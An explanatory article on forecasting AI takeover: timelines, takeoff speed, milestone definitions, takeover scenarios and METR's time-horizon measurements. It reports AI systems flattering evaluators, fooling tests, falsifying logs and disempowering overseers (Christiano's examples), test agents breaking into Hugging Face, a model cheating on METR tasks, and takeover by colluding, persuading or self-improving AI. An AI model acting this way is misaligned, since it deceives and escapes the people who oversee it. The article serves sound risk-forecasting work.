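# Timelines and takeoff speed for AI systems able to seize power: how the forecasts are made and used

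## What the forecasts are about

Forecasts of AI takeover estimate when artificial intelligence could become able to overpower human institutions, how quickly its abilities would rise to that level, and how likely a takeover would then be. Safety researchers use them to decide which work to do first. Paul Christiano gave one of the starkest on 9 November 2026, in the first of his three Hinton Lectures in Toronto, when he said that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, once headed safety at the US government's main AI agency, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026.

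He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would have about as much effect as one person trying to stop the US military.

Christiano would count a loss of control to AI as a takeover even if everybody lived, though he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon after. The definition excludes a general who uses obedient AI to seize a country, because the AI is serving the general's goals. A serious hacking incident also falls far short of a takeover. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company Hugging Face. In his lectures, Christiano describes the attack as following nearly the same course as a takeover attempt, but without the ambition to take over fully.

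### Several quantities in one sentence

People who reject Christiano's sentence may disagree with different parts of it. Some doubt the date when takeover-capable AI will arrive, meaning AI that would probably succeed if it tried to take over, whether or not it would ever try. A probability distribution over the date of a milestone like this is called a timeline.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI passes from one stated high milestone to a much higher one, such as from automated programming to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks). Timelines and takeoff speed can vary independently. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues for one combination, in which artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most human intellectual work) arrives soon but AI then improves gradually. The opposite combination,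 in which AGI arrives late and AI then improves suddenly, is just as coherent.

The forecasts also depend on the chance that a capable system tries to seize power, which depends on misalignment, meaning that the system pursues goals other than the ones its developers intended. Developers train current systems partly by letting them act, scoring the results and strengthening whatever behavior scored well. This can strengthen good work, but also behavior that only looks good to the grader. In the 2023 talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano described increasingly serious examples of such behavior. A system might flatter its evaluators, write code that fools their tests, falsify logs, or compromise a server so that nobody can work out what happened. In the most extreme case, AI systems disempower the humans who could later lower the score. Christiano said it was unclear whether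 marking down the lesser offenses that humans catch would teach a system to behave or only to avoid the kinds of offenses that get caught.

Most of this worry is about agents, which are AI systems that work toward a goal over many steps, running programs and responding to the results. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has little opportunity to seize power.

Finally, an attempt to seize power might fail. Christiano guessed in the 2023 talk that if every deep-learning system then in existence had turned on humanity at once, people would probably have been OK. He expected that to change. Even in his optimistic futures, AI systems acting together could eventually take over. Those futures are optimistic because developers reach that point only once they have good reason to think the systems would not try.

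A rough formula puts the pieces together, with the vertical bar standing for "given":

P(takeover by year T) ≈ P(capable AI exists by T) × P(it tries | it exists) × P(it succeeds | it tries)

The formula is rough because a system below the threshold might try to seize power anyway and succeed by luck, and because a system that appears in December has little time to act before the year ends. The formula also omits takeoff speed, which affects every term. A faster takeoff makes the capable system arrive sooner and leaves less time to find and fix misalignment and less time for governments to prepare.

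### Medians and conditions

Since nobody knows these dates, a forecast should be a spread of probabilities. The number in headlines is usually the median, the point with half the probability on either side. Tom Davidson, who built one of the main models of takeoff, gave a typical spread in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* for the time from AI that can do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to AI that can do all of them. He put about 10% on less than three months, 25% on less than a year, 50% on less than three years and 80% on less than ten. Quoting only his median of three years leaves out the 10% chance that takeoff lasts less than three months and the 20% chance that it lasts more than ten years.

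Davidson's figures are also conditional, since they apply only if AGI arrives by 2100. Such conditions are easily lost when a forecast is repeated. In *Driverless*, a report on the Toronto lectures, Wells (2026) wrote that Christiano put the chance of takeover in the next three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible. In the transcript, Christiano gave no date for the coin flip. He applied it to a world that builds AI in the quickest and easiest way it can, and he used the vaguer phrase "high risk" for the next three years. He also said that he had no quantitative model behind any such number.

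The coin flip is a fastest-path forecast, which assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible and that nobody deliberately slows it. An all-things-considered forecast also accounts for slowdowns, regulation, accidents and mistakes in the forecaster's own model. Combining figures from the two kinds of forecast gives meaningless results. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), a week after the first lecture, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year and something nearer 10% than 1% for takeover in the same year. Dividing the second figure by the first does not show that superintelligence, once built, takes over about 30% of the time, because only the first figure assumes that nobody slows down.

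### From automated research to power

Christiano's reason for expecting so much so soon is that AI may take over the job of improving AI. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), a report on his second lecture, uses the common name for this, recursive self-improvement: AI systems design, train and deploy more capable successors. Most near-term forecasts of takeover-capable AI can be written as a sum along that path:

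date of capable AI = date of fully automated AI research + takeoff to superintelligence + lag to real-world power

On a loose definition, AI research is fully automated when AI does the research and engineering that improves AI, and removing the humans would barely slow progress. In September 2026, Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* noted OpenAI's prediction that it might have the capabilities for this within 18 months. His own estimate ranged from several months to several years.

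What happens next depends heavily on compute, the computation that AI runs on. Training compute is used to build a model, and inference compute is used to run it. Once a company has trained a model, it can use the same chips to run many copies, so the first system able to do an AI researcher's job would quickly provide many researchers. Better algorithms would then improve these automated researchers and let the company run more of them, and they would search for still better algorithms. But improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and experiments need chips, which better ideas do not immediately supply.

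According to the personal statement, if the loop sustains acceleration anyway, six months would bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Christiano calls the existing evidence on this very uncertain. In the second lecture, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he put the chance of sustained acceleration at about two thirds, up from 50% two months earlier, and described the data as low-confidence.

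People most often leave out the lag between building a superintelligence and its being able to seize power. A superintelligence on a server controls no factories or soldiers. In the 2023 talk, Christiano pictured AI systems already running warehouses, data centers, investment firms and much of law enforcement before anything went wrong. In that case the lag is close to zero, because humans have already handed over power. By Patel's interview, he was arguing that even a system trained entirely inside a data center could leave humans with very little chance of controlling it. That claim is much stronger, and the forecast date depends on whether it is true.

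The median time for the whole chain can differ from the sum of the medians of its links. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two links each take one, two or nine years with equal probability, independently of each other. Each has a median of two years, but five of the nine equally likely combinations total ten years or more, and the median total is ten years rather than four. Real links have long tails of this kind. They are also correlated, since whatever makes automated research arrive early, such as plentiful chips, may also speed up the takeoff. Forecasters who account for this simulate the whole chain many times and take the median of the results.

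### Where the takeoff debate came from

The idea of a self-accelerating loop dates back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, debated how long the explosion would take before thousands of blog readers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people inventing many technologies and each invention making the next one possible. Yudkowsky expected a sharp jump by a single project, over weeks or hours.

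Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) named three takeoff speeds. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The research group AI Impacts, which collected these definitions, pointed out that the criteria for whether a takeoff had happened at all were generally ambiguous.

In 2018 Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes more than two decades, so even his slow takeoff would be unprecedented for the world economy, and it would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale, where slow means decades. Christiano expected a slow takeoff. He argued that people usually build a worse version of a thing before the good one, and that a somewhat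 worse superhuman AI would already be very valuable, so the economy should be visibly transformed before the most powerful systems exist. He thought the best counterexample was evolution, since chimpanzees are a slightly worse version of humans but have had far less impact. He found the analogy weak because evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, as developers do with AI.

The 2026 warnings drew attention partly because of this history. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) described Christiano as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff. His view may have changed less than that suggests. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) judged it remarkably close, apart from the timing, to what Christiano might have described in 2016.

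### Why researchers stopped measuring takeoff by output

World output turned out to be a poor yardstick for the speed of AI progress, despite the advantage that statisticians already measure it. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains why by splitting the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else.

In an invented example, the AI part of the economy starts at a thousandth the size of the rest and grows fivefold every year, while the rest grows 3% a year. Total output then rises by about 3%, 5%, 12% and 44% in the first four years, and by 145% in the fifth. Output grew by only 75% over the four years before that first one-year doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though the AI part grew at a constant rate throughout. If the AI part instead triples each year, also a constant rate, the takeoff counts as slow.

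A more serious problem is that power can change hands before economic output rises, so a forecaster who waits for growth statistics could notice too late for anyone to act. By 1700 European states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output did not pick up much until around 1850. Factories and hospitals may need years to adopt a new technology, whereas an AI system taking control only has to neutralize whoever could stop it. Yudkowsky mainly expects an extreme case of this, in which growth stays at ordinary rates until the day everybody dies and neither of Christiano's doublings ever happens.

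So researchers turned to milestones in what AI can do. Davidson, for example, measures takeoff from the point when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks to the point when it can do 100%, whether or not any company has bought the software. This measure also showed that "slow" was a misleading name for a gradual takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares his three-year takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. Many readers had taken "slow" to mean that there would be plenty of time.

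A forecast of takeoff speed depends on which milestones the forecaster chooses. Davidson put the chance of a takeoff shorter than three years at about 50% when he started counting from AI that can do 20% of the economy's work. The chance fell to about 30% when he counted from AI that can do 20% of AI research to AI that can do all of it, though his beliefs about the technology were the same. He expects AI to automate AI research before the wider economy, so progress would already be accelerating by the time AI could do 20% of the economy's work.

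## Deciding which ability to put a date on

When AI will be able to seize power depends on how clever it is, what it has access to, how many copies of it are running, and how strong the defenders are. Two forecasters who expect AI to be equally clever in 2030 may still disagree about whether it could take over. An AI that could overpower the governments of 2026 might fail against governments that had spent five years securing their computers with AI they trusted. The same AI is more dangerous running a country's weapons factories than answering questions from a locked data center, and a million copies working together can do much that one copy can't.

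Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, came close to dating the ability directly in her predictions for 2026 in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits. She gave a 0.5% chance of an "unrecoverable loss of control" by the end of the year, in which a population of AI systems escapes all human control and could survive even a highly coordinated attempt by the US military to destroy or recapture it. Her definition specifies the defender, but it isn't quite takeover, because AI systems could hold out against an army without ruling anybody. In another Planned Obsolescence post, from January 2026, Cotra called dating the ability to take over "much more confusing" than dating her preferred milestone, partly because it's unclear what counts as a takeover.

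Forecasters date a better-defined ability that should arrive at around the same time as the ability to seize power. Which ability they choose makes a large difference to the forecast. Cotra estimated that, by the end of 2026, there was a 10% chance of nearly full automation of AI research, a 5% chance of AI that outdoes the leading human expert in every field, and a 2.5% chance of AI that could survive without humans.

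### The usual stand-ins

Many forecasts still give a date for artificial general intelligence. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) largely drops the term, because people define it differently, and instead gives dates for a sequence of more precise milestones.

The earliest milestone is the automated coder, which could do as much of a leading AI company's coding by itself as the company's human coders could do without AI. The company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding, but the engineers might still be useful, so the milestone is weaker than it sounds. It is also much weaker than the "superhuman coder" in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, an earlier forecast from the same group. A company with a superhuman coder could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, each working far faster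 than a person. The dates the two forecasts give for these milestones are therefore not directly comparable.

An automated coder could write enormous amounts of software and could probably find security holes in other people's. It might still lack research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results, and it might not be able to do anything away from a computer. Its arrival is therefore too early to mark the point when AI could seize power, unless hacking alone is enough.

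Full automation of AI research also requires research taste. In the AI Futures Project's strict version, it makes all human researchers obsolete. Many forecasts are built around this milestone because it could start the loop in which AI speeds up its own development. But the first system to reach it might be excellent at training neural networks and mediocre at persuading generals or running supply chains. The milestone would then come before the ability to seize power, by however long the takeoff lasts. That gap can be an advantage for safety work, which needs a warning before takeover.

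Top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It could plan a campaign, design a virus and negotiate as well as the best people alive. Cotra's stricter definition requires an AI to beat the world's leading expert in any domain at ambitious long-term goals, using comparable time and money. Such an AI would be a better physicist than Einstein and better at statecraft than Kissinger.

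Neither version specifies the number of copies. One copy might be about as dangerous as one extraordinarily gifted person, while ten million might be more powerful than any government. Tom Davidson's takeoff report for Open Philanthropy dealt with this by counting a share of tasks as automatable only when there is enough computing power to replace every human doing them. Without such a condition, TED-AI could arrive before AI is able to seize power. It could also arrive later than that, if an AI with only some of those skills could already seize power.

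Superintelligence has to be much better than the best humans. The AI Futures Project tries to quantify this by requiring the gap between the AI and the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. Chess ratings make these gaps easy to calculate, but statecraft has no rating scale. Superintelligence may arrive after AI is already able to seize power, because something well short of it might be enough. It may also arrive before then, if superhuman software can't seize power without factories and robots.

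Self-sufficient AI is the only one of these milestones that includes physical infrastructure. Cotra defines it as a population of AI systems, together with their chips, power plants and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. AI systems that killed everyone before reaching this point would also destroy themselves. But AI systems could rule the world while humans still did the manual work, so the ability to take over could come before self-sufficiency.

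*How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* is a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots. Cotra thought AI would more likely than not stop needing humans within ten years, while Lee gave a median of 50 years. Cotra also suggested weaker milestones based on how many humans the AI population still needs. She guessed that it currently needs tens of millions. Once it needs only thousands or hundreds, coerced workers or willing defectors could keep it going.

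Lee doubted that thousands would be enough, because the last 1% of the work is spread across so many places that need someone on site, such as a mine in Chile. But he accepted that AI could run a whole society by directing willing human workers through cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace those workers. So even someone with Lee's timelines might expect takeover-capable AI long before self-sufficient AI.

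### Cotra's six milestones

Later in early 2026, Cotra set out a more systematic scheme in Planned Obsolescence, based on how much a sector's output would fall if every human stopped working in it.

Tractors and combine harvesters would sit idle without people, so removing all human labor from farming would still cut output by 100%, as it would have in 1000 AD. If the machines were taken away instead, Cotra guesses that yields would fall by well over 90%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because humans and machines depend on each other. The second figure therefore doesn't show that machines already do 90% of the farming and have only 10% left to take over.

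A sector reaches adequacy when machines can keep it going without humans, however badly. It reaches parity when losing the AI would hurt the sector more than losing the humans. Humans may still be much better at some of the work, but their labor as a whole matters less than the AI's. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the humans left. Chess has already reached this stage, since a human who teams up with a computer can do no better than defer to it on every move.

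Cotra applies the three thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything needed to make and run AI systems, from chip factories and their equipment to power plants.

| Milestone | What happens if all the humans stop working | Cotra's timing, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI research adequacy | Research continues, but barely | Within a couple of years, if not already |
| AI research parity | Research slows, but by less than if the AI stopped | Median early 2030 |
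| AI research supremacy | Research speeds up | Within about a year of research parity |
| AI production adequacy | Machines just manage to make and power more AI | After research supremacy |
| AI production parity | Production falls, but by less than if the AI stopped | Median mid 2032 |
| AI production supremacy | Production rises | After production parity |

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, compares the two medians with his own in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. The other timings follow Cotra's reasoning in her post. She thinks research parity would give the field the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands, so supremacy would follow quickly. The resulting AI would learn new skills, including how to operate robots and factories, from far less data. Automating production would then mainly require building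 enough machines. Lee's doubts about robots apply to that last step.

Cotra's best guess at the time was that if AI agents were left to do research alone, they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she said she wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that they had already reached adequacy. Adequacy would be easy to miss, because no company would hand its research to AI that could barely do it.

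Production supremacy is far too late a marker for takeover. Cotra expects every country to rely on a fully automated military by then, and taking over the world would be trivial for AI systems that wanted to. Greenblatt's version of production parity may be a better marker, because it also covers winning wars, including strategy, tactics and logistics. But parity compares AI without humans to humans without modern AI, and in a real conflict the human side would keep whatever AI it still trusted.

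### How much the definition changes the date

In her predictions for 2026, Cotra said that AI research would count as fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. A year's worth of progress would then take less than 16 months. She called the threshold "pretty arbitrary", since nothing changes at 25%. Adequacy and supremacy are less arbitrary thresholds, because work can first continue without humans at adequacy, and humans become a burden at supremacy.

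Other forecasters use different thresholds. Greenblatt's definition of full automation allows removing the humans to slow the work by only about 5%. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) instead gives the share of the work that is automated, which isn't comparable with either number. If the last 1% were indispensable and only humans could do it, removing them would still stop all the work.

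Cotra claims that when timelines are only a few years long, changing the definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple the median timeline. Moving the threshold for research automation seems to matter much less. Greenblatt, for example, gave a 30% chance of research parity by the end of 2028 and about a 26% chance of full automation, his stricter threshold, by the same date.

Switching from a research milestone to a production milestone matters more. Counting from spring 2026, Cotra's median for research parity was a little under four years away, and her median for production parity was a little over six, about 1.6 times as long. Greenblatt's medians, early 2031 and late 2034, give a ratio of about 1.75, though his later milestone includes war. The wait triples only between research adequacy, which Cotra expected within a couple of years, and production parity, so her claim holds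 for milestones that far apart but not for neighboring ones.

Wording alone can have a bigger effect. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics. Their median date was 2047 (24 years away) for machines that can without help do any task better than people, but 2116 (93 years away) for machines that can take over every job completely. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job. Most of the difference therefore probably comes from how people answer survey questions.

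Cotra's forecasts also seem slightly inconsistent with each other. Self-sufficient AI is close to production adequacy, which has to come before production parity. In the debate with Lee, she gave self-sufficient AI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, yet her median forecast for production parity was mid-2032. Perhaps she changed her mind between the two forecasts, or thinks that growing indefinitely is much harder than barely producing anything.

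Subtracting one median date from another does not give a takeoff speed. Greenblatt's medians for research parity and TED-AI are around 3.5 years apart, but if parity arrives before 2035, his median for the time between them is about 1.75 years.

### The point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date to use for planning is the point of no return rather than the takeover itself. The point of no return is when the people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. Someone choosing a career needs this date, because a long training is wasted if it ends after it.

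In one of his examples, a company has contained a superhuman AI, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon build and release their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. The released AIs might take years to conquer the world, but it is already too late to prevent that. In another example, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and make so much money that slowing them down becomes politically impossible. In a third, AI that is good at little except persuasion makes public debate so tribal that governments can no longer take the risk seriously.

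The persuasion example is the biggest problem for the other milestones, because in it humans lose their chance before AI can automate research or run a factory. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo made a similar complaint about economic milestones, including Cotra's older definition of transformative AI. She defined it as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable.

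The point of no return is the right date for many decisions, but it's even harder to forecast than takeover because it depends on politics, how fast safety research could move, and what the people involved are willing to try. There may not be a single date, since Kokotajlo allows that humans could lose influence gradually over several years and might already be losing it. If a movement gave up because it believed the point had passed, nobody could easily show it was wrong. A more workable approach is to forecast when something observable, such as research parity, will happen, and then estimate how far ahead of it the important decisions have to be made.

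### Working backwards from takeover scenarios

Another way to choose a milestone is to imagine how a takeover might happen and list the abilities it would need. PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, which both work to reduce existential risk from AI, do this on a website announced in *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* (Otto, 2026). They started from nine dangerous capabilities named in a 2023 paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, and track AI scores on existing tests of them.

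TakeOverBench has four takeover scenarios. A takeover using weapons of mass destruction requires seven capabilities, including hacking, long-term planning and an AI's ability to spread copies of itself. A takeover by persuasion requires six. Collusion among AI systems that already hold powerful positions requires only long-term planning, political strategy and awareness of their own situation. Takeover by self-improvement requires only skill at AI development.

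No single ability works as a stand-in for the ability to seize power in every scenario. The date of automated AI research matters a great deal if AI systems gain power through self-improvement, but much less if they collude while doing jobs that humans gave them.

The site is a weak measure of the distance to takeover, though. Its makers acknowledge that some scores may not reflect the dangerous abilities they are meant to measure, and that many tests go out of date within months. A rising score also doesn't show what score would be high enough for a takeover. TakeOverBench's *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding* describes such a takeover only as "possible" once AI has the listed capabilities. Its probability still depends on the defenders, the AIs' access and the number of copies.

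The four scenarios could also be the wrong ones, since a takeover could easily happen in a way they don't cover. *How plausible are AI takeover scenarios?*, an older comparison of seven scenarios, cites a survey in which safety and governance researchers estimated that three of the seven covered half of existential catastrophes from AI.

### A checklist for milestones

A reader who meets a date for some AI milestone can ask the following.

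- What would show that it had happened? No company will fire all its researchers to test for parity, so the forecaster has to name evidence that people can actually collect. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* took a vague prediction of "powerful AI" by the AI company Anthropic and restated it precisely enough to be proved wrong. On that reading, the post gave it about a 6% chance.
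- Do the vague words have numbers attached? "Virtually all", "much better" and "full automation" can each cover very different systems.
- Is the link to current measurements stable? An AI Futures Project update in 2026 reported that Kokotajlo had cut the length of task he thought an automated coder must handle from three years of human work to one, because a single new model had impressed him. The milestone hadn't changed, but the measurement he used for it had.
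- Does the AI have to be doing the work already, or only be able to? Self-sufficiency requires companies to have built and deployed the robots.
- How many copies are there, and what do they cost to run?
- Whose AI counts? A company may use a model internally for months before the public sees it.
- What does the forecast assume about the pace of development? The dates in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), for example, are fastest-path forecasts.
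- Would takeover-capable AI come before the milestone or after it, and by roughly how long? A forecaster who can't answer this has dated something, but not the ability to seize power.

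## Measuring how close current systems are

Anyone who forecasts when an automated coder will arrive has to judge how close today's systems are to being one. Many forecasters start from METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human needs, so a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has roughly an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The AI usually finishes several times faster. The horizon doesn't measure how long an AI can work unattended, though people often read it that way.

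### How METR builds a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR designs them to be self-contained, with clear results that software can check. It hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. For most tasks, the official length is the geometric mean time of only the successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

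METR next gives the same tasks to the AI model. It connects the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and returns their results. It adjusts the scaffold on a few practice tasks, and then the model makes six independent attempts at each task in a larger set. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets the score without doing the work.

Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the fall. One way to write the curve is

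P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. At t = h the formula gives exactly one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve gives 80%.

The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave METR's first results for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. A model with a five-hour 50% horizon can therefore fail often on work that takes a person half an hour. Putting both horizons into the formula gives b ≈ 0.58, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third. The same curve would put the 99% horizon at about seven seconds, but that figure is unreliable because it is so far from the points used to fit the curve. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring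 them would take many more very short tasks.

How much this matters for takeover depends on the consequences of failure. An AI looking for a security hole can fail a hundred times and lose nothing, so a 50% horizon may even understate the danger. But if a plan had 20 steps, each with an 80% chance of working, and a single failure alerted the defenders, the plan would succeed only about 1% of the time.

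Even the 50% figure is an average over quite different tasks. METR looked at how OpenAI's GPT-5 did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results across runs on the rest. The time horizon also reflects the length of individual tasks, not the total amount of work. A thousand separate one-hour math problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous ones.

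### From four minutes to a working week

Most of the early figures below come from METR (2026), which released version 1.1 of its task suite in January and remeasured 14 models.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
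| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | No reliable upper limit |

The growth is very large on any reading, but the individual values are less reliable than they look. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme curves. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the January value for Opus 4.5 could be as much as an hour too high.

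Changing the tasks mattered more: when METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. Old models looked weaker and new ones stronger, which made progress look faster. METR thinks the new suite is better, but says it drew the added tasks from a slightly different range of difficulty. Anyone comparing two horizons therefore has to check that they come from the same version of the suite.

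The intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because METR was running out of hard tasks. To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR could say fairly confidently that the model was better than earlier ones, but not by how much. David Rein of METR stressed on Twitter that the noise in the result was extreme.

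By the time of Mythos Preview, METR's task suite had almost no tasks long enough to measure the most capable models. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take humans 16 hours or longer, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on the suite are unreliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated, meaning that models were close to solving everything in it.

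OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exposed another weakness in June 2026, because it cheated on tasks so often that its time horizon depended on how METR scored the cheating. The horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating runs as failures, about 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

Each number measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures honest work, but it may understate what the model could do if it tried. Throwing out the runs with cheating assumes that the model cheats about equally often on tasks it could and couldn't do honestly, which seems unlikely. Counting those runs as successes mostly measures how good the model is at getting past the scorer. Someone forecasting automated research would want something close to the lowest number, since a company can't use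 research that only looks finished. Someone forecasting takeover has less reason to ignore the cheating, because deceiving the people in charge is part of the danger.

### METR's November update

METR published its next set of horizons on 20 November 2026, using longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reported that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A 40-hour week is 2.5 times the 16 hours that METR gave as a minimum for Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview's true horizon could have been well above that minimum, and the tasks have changed since, so the two figures don't show how much the models improved. The update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and its full title adds that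 these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Very long tasks are hard to time, because paying several experts to spend a week or a month on the same problem is expensive and some of them will fail. Even in the January suite, METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the other 26 lengths were estimates. If experts systematically overestimate how long big projects take, the longest horizon estimates will be too high.

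The other difficulty is finding work whose quality software can't check. Developers have made their models better at coding and math largely by training them on scored attempts, and a computer can score a program or a proof at almost no cost. But it may take years to find out whether a research direction was worth choosing. So METR's new tasks included designing evaluations of AI, which its own researchers then judged, and rating philosophical arguments.

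*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models were worse than humans at rating arguments. The summary also describes Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while Faisal says no model clears it. Perhaps a design can clear METR's bar even if its staff wouldn't use it.

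Models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar", so models have improved quickly at this kind of judgment too, whatever the bar means. That is evidence against the view that AI can't learn judgment. But nobody can fit a trend to a couple of verbal grades, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to stay hard to establish.

### Clean tasks and real work

METR has warned for some time against taking a time horizon of one working week to mean that an AI could do a week of an employee's work. Its human testers know as little about a project as a new hire does, so a task in the suite that takes them two hours might take an experienced employee much less time. The AI's performance also dropped substantially when people judged its work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

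*Against the METR graph*, by Nathan Witkin, quotes METR's original paper as describing tasks with automatic scoring, no other agents to cooperate or compete with, few limits on resources and little penalty for mistakes. Witkin argues that a chart based on such tasks provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or pose an existential threat. He also thinks METR timed too few people and recruited too many of them from its own network.

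The chart may still be useful despite this, since a badly calibrated measure can track real improvement.

Witkin's list shows that the chart is worse for forecasting takeover than for forecasting office work, because a takeover involves opponents who adapt, shortages of chips and money, and mistakes that can end the whole attempt.

Companies have started to publish figures on how their own staff use AI, and these show much weaker performance than the benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculated from them that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for broken tools. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

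Some of that gap comes from differences in whose working time is measured. Naam notes that an expert in a particular field could be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR times. Adjusting for the full factor of ten still leaves a gap of about threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Google, so real work seems harder for AI than METR's tasks of the same length. Employees also choose which tasks to give the models. If they give better models messier problems, the measured success rate could stay flat while the models improve, so the company figures are an unreliable guide to the rate of progress.

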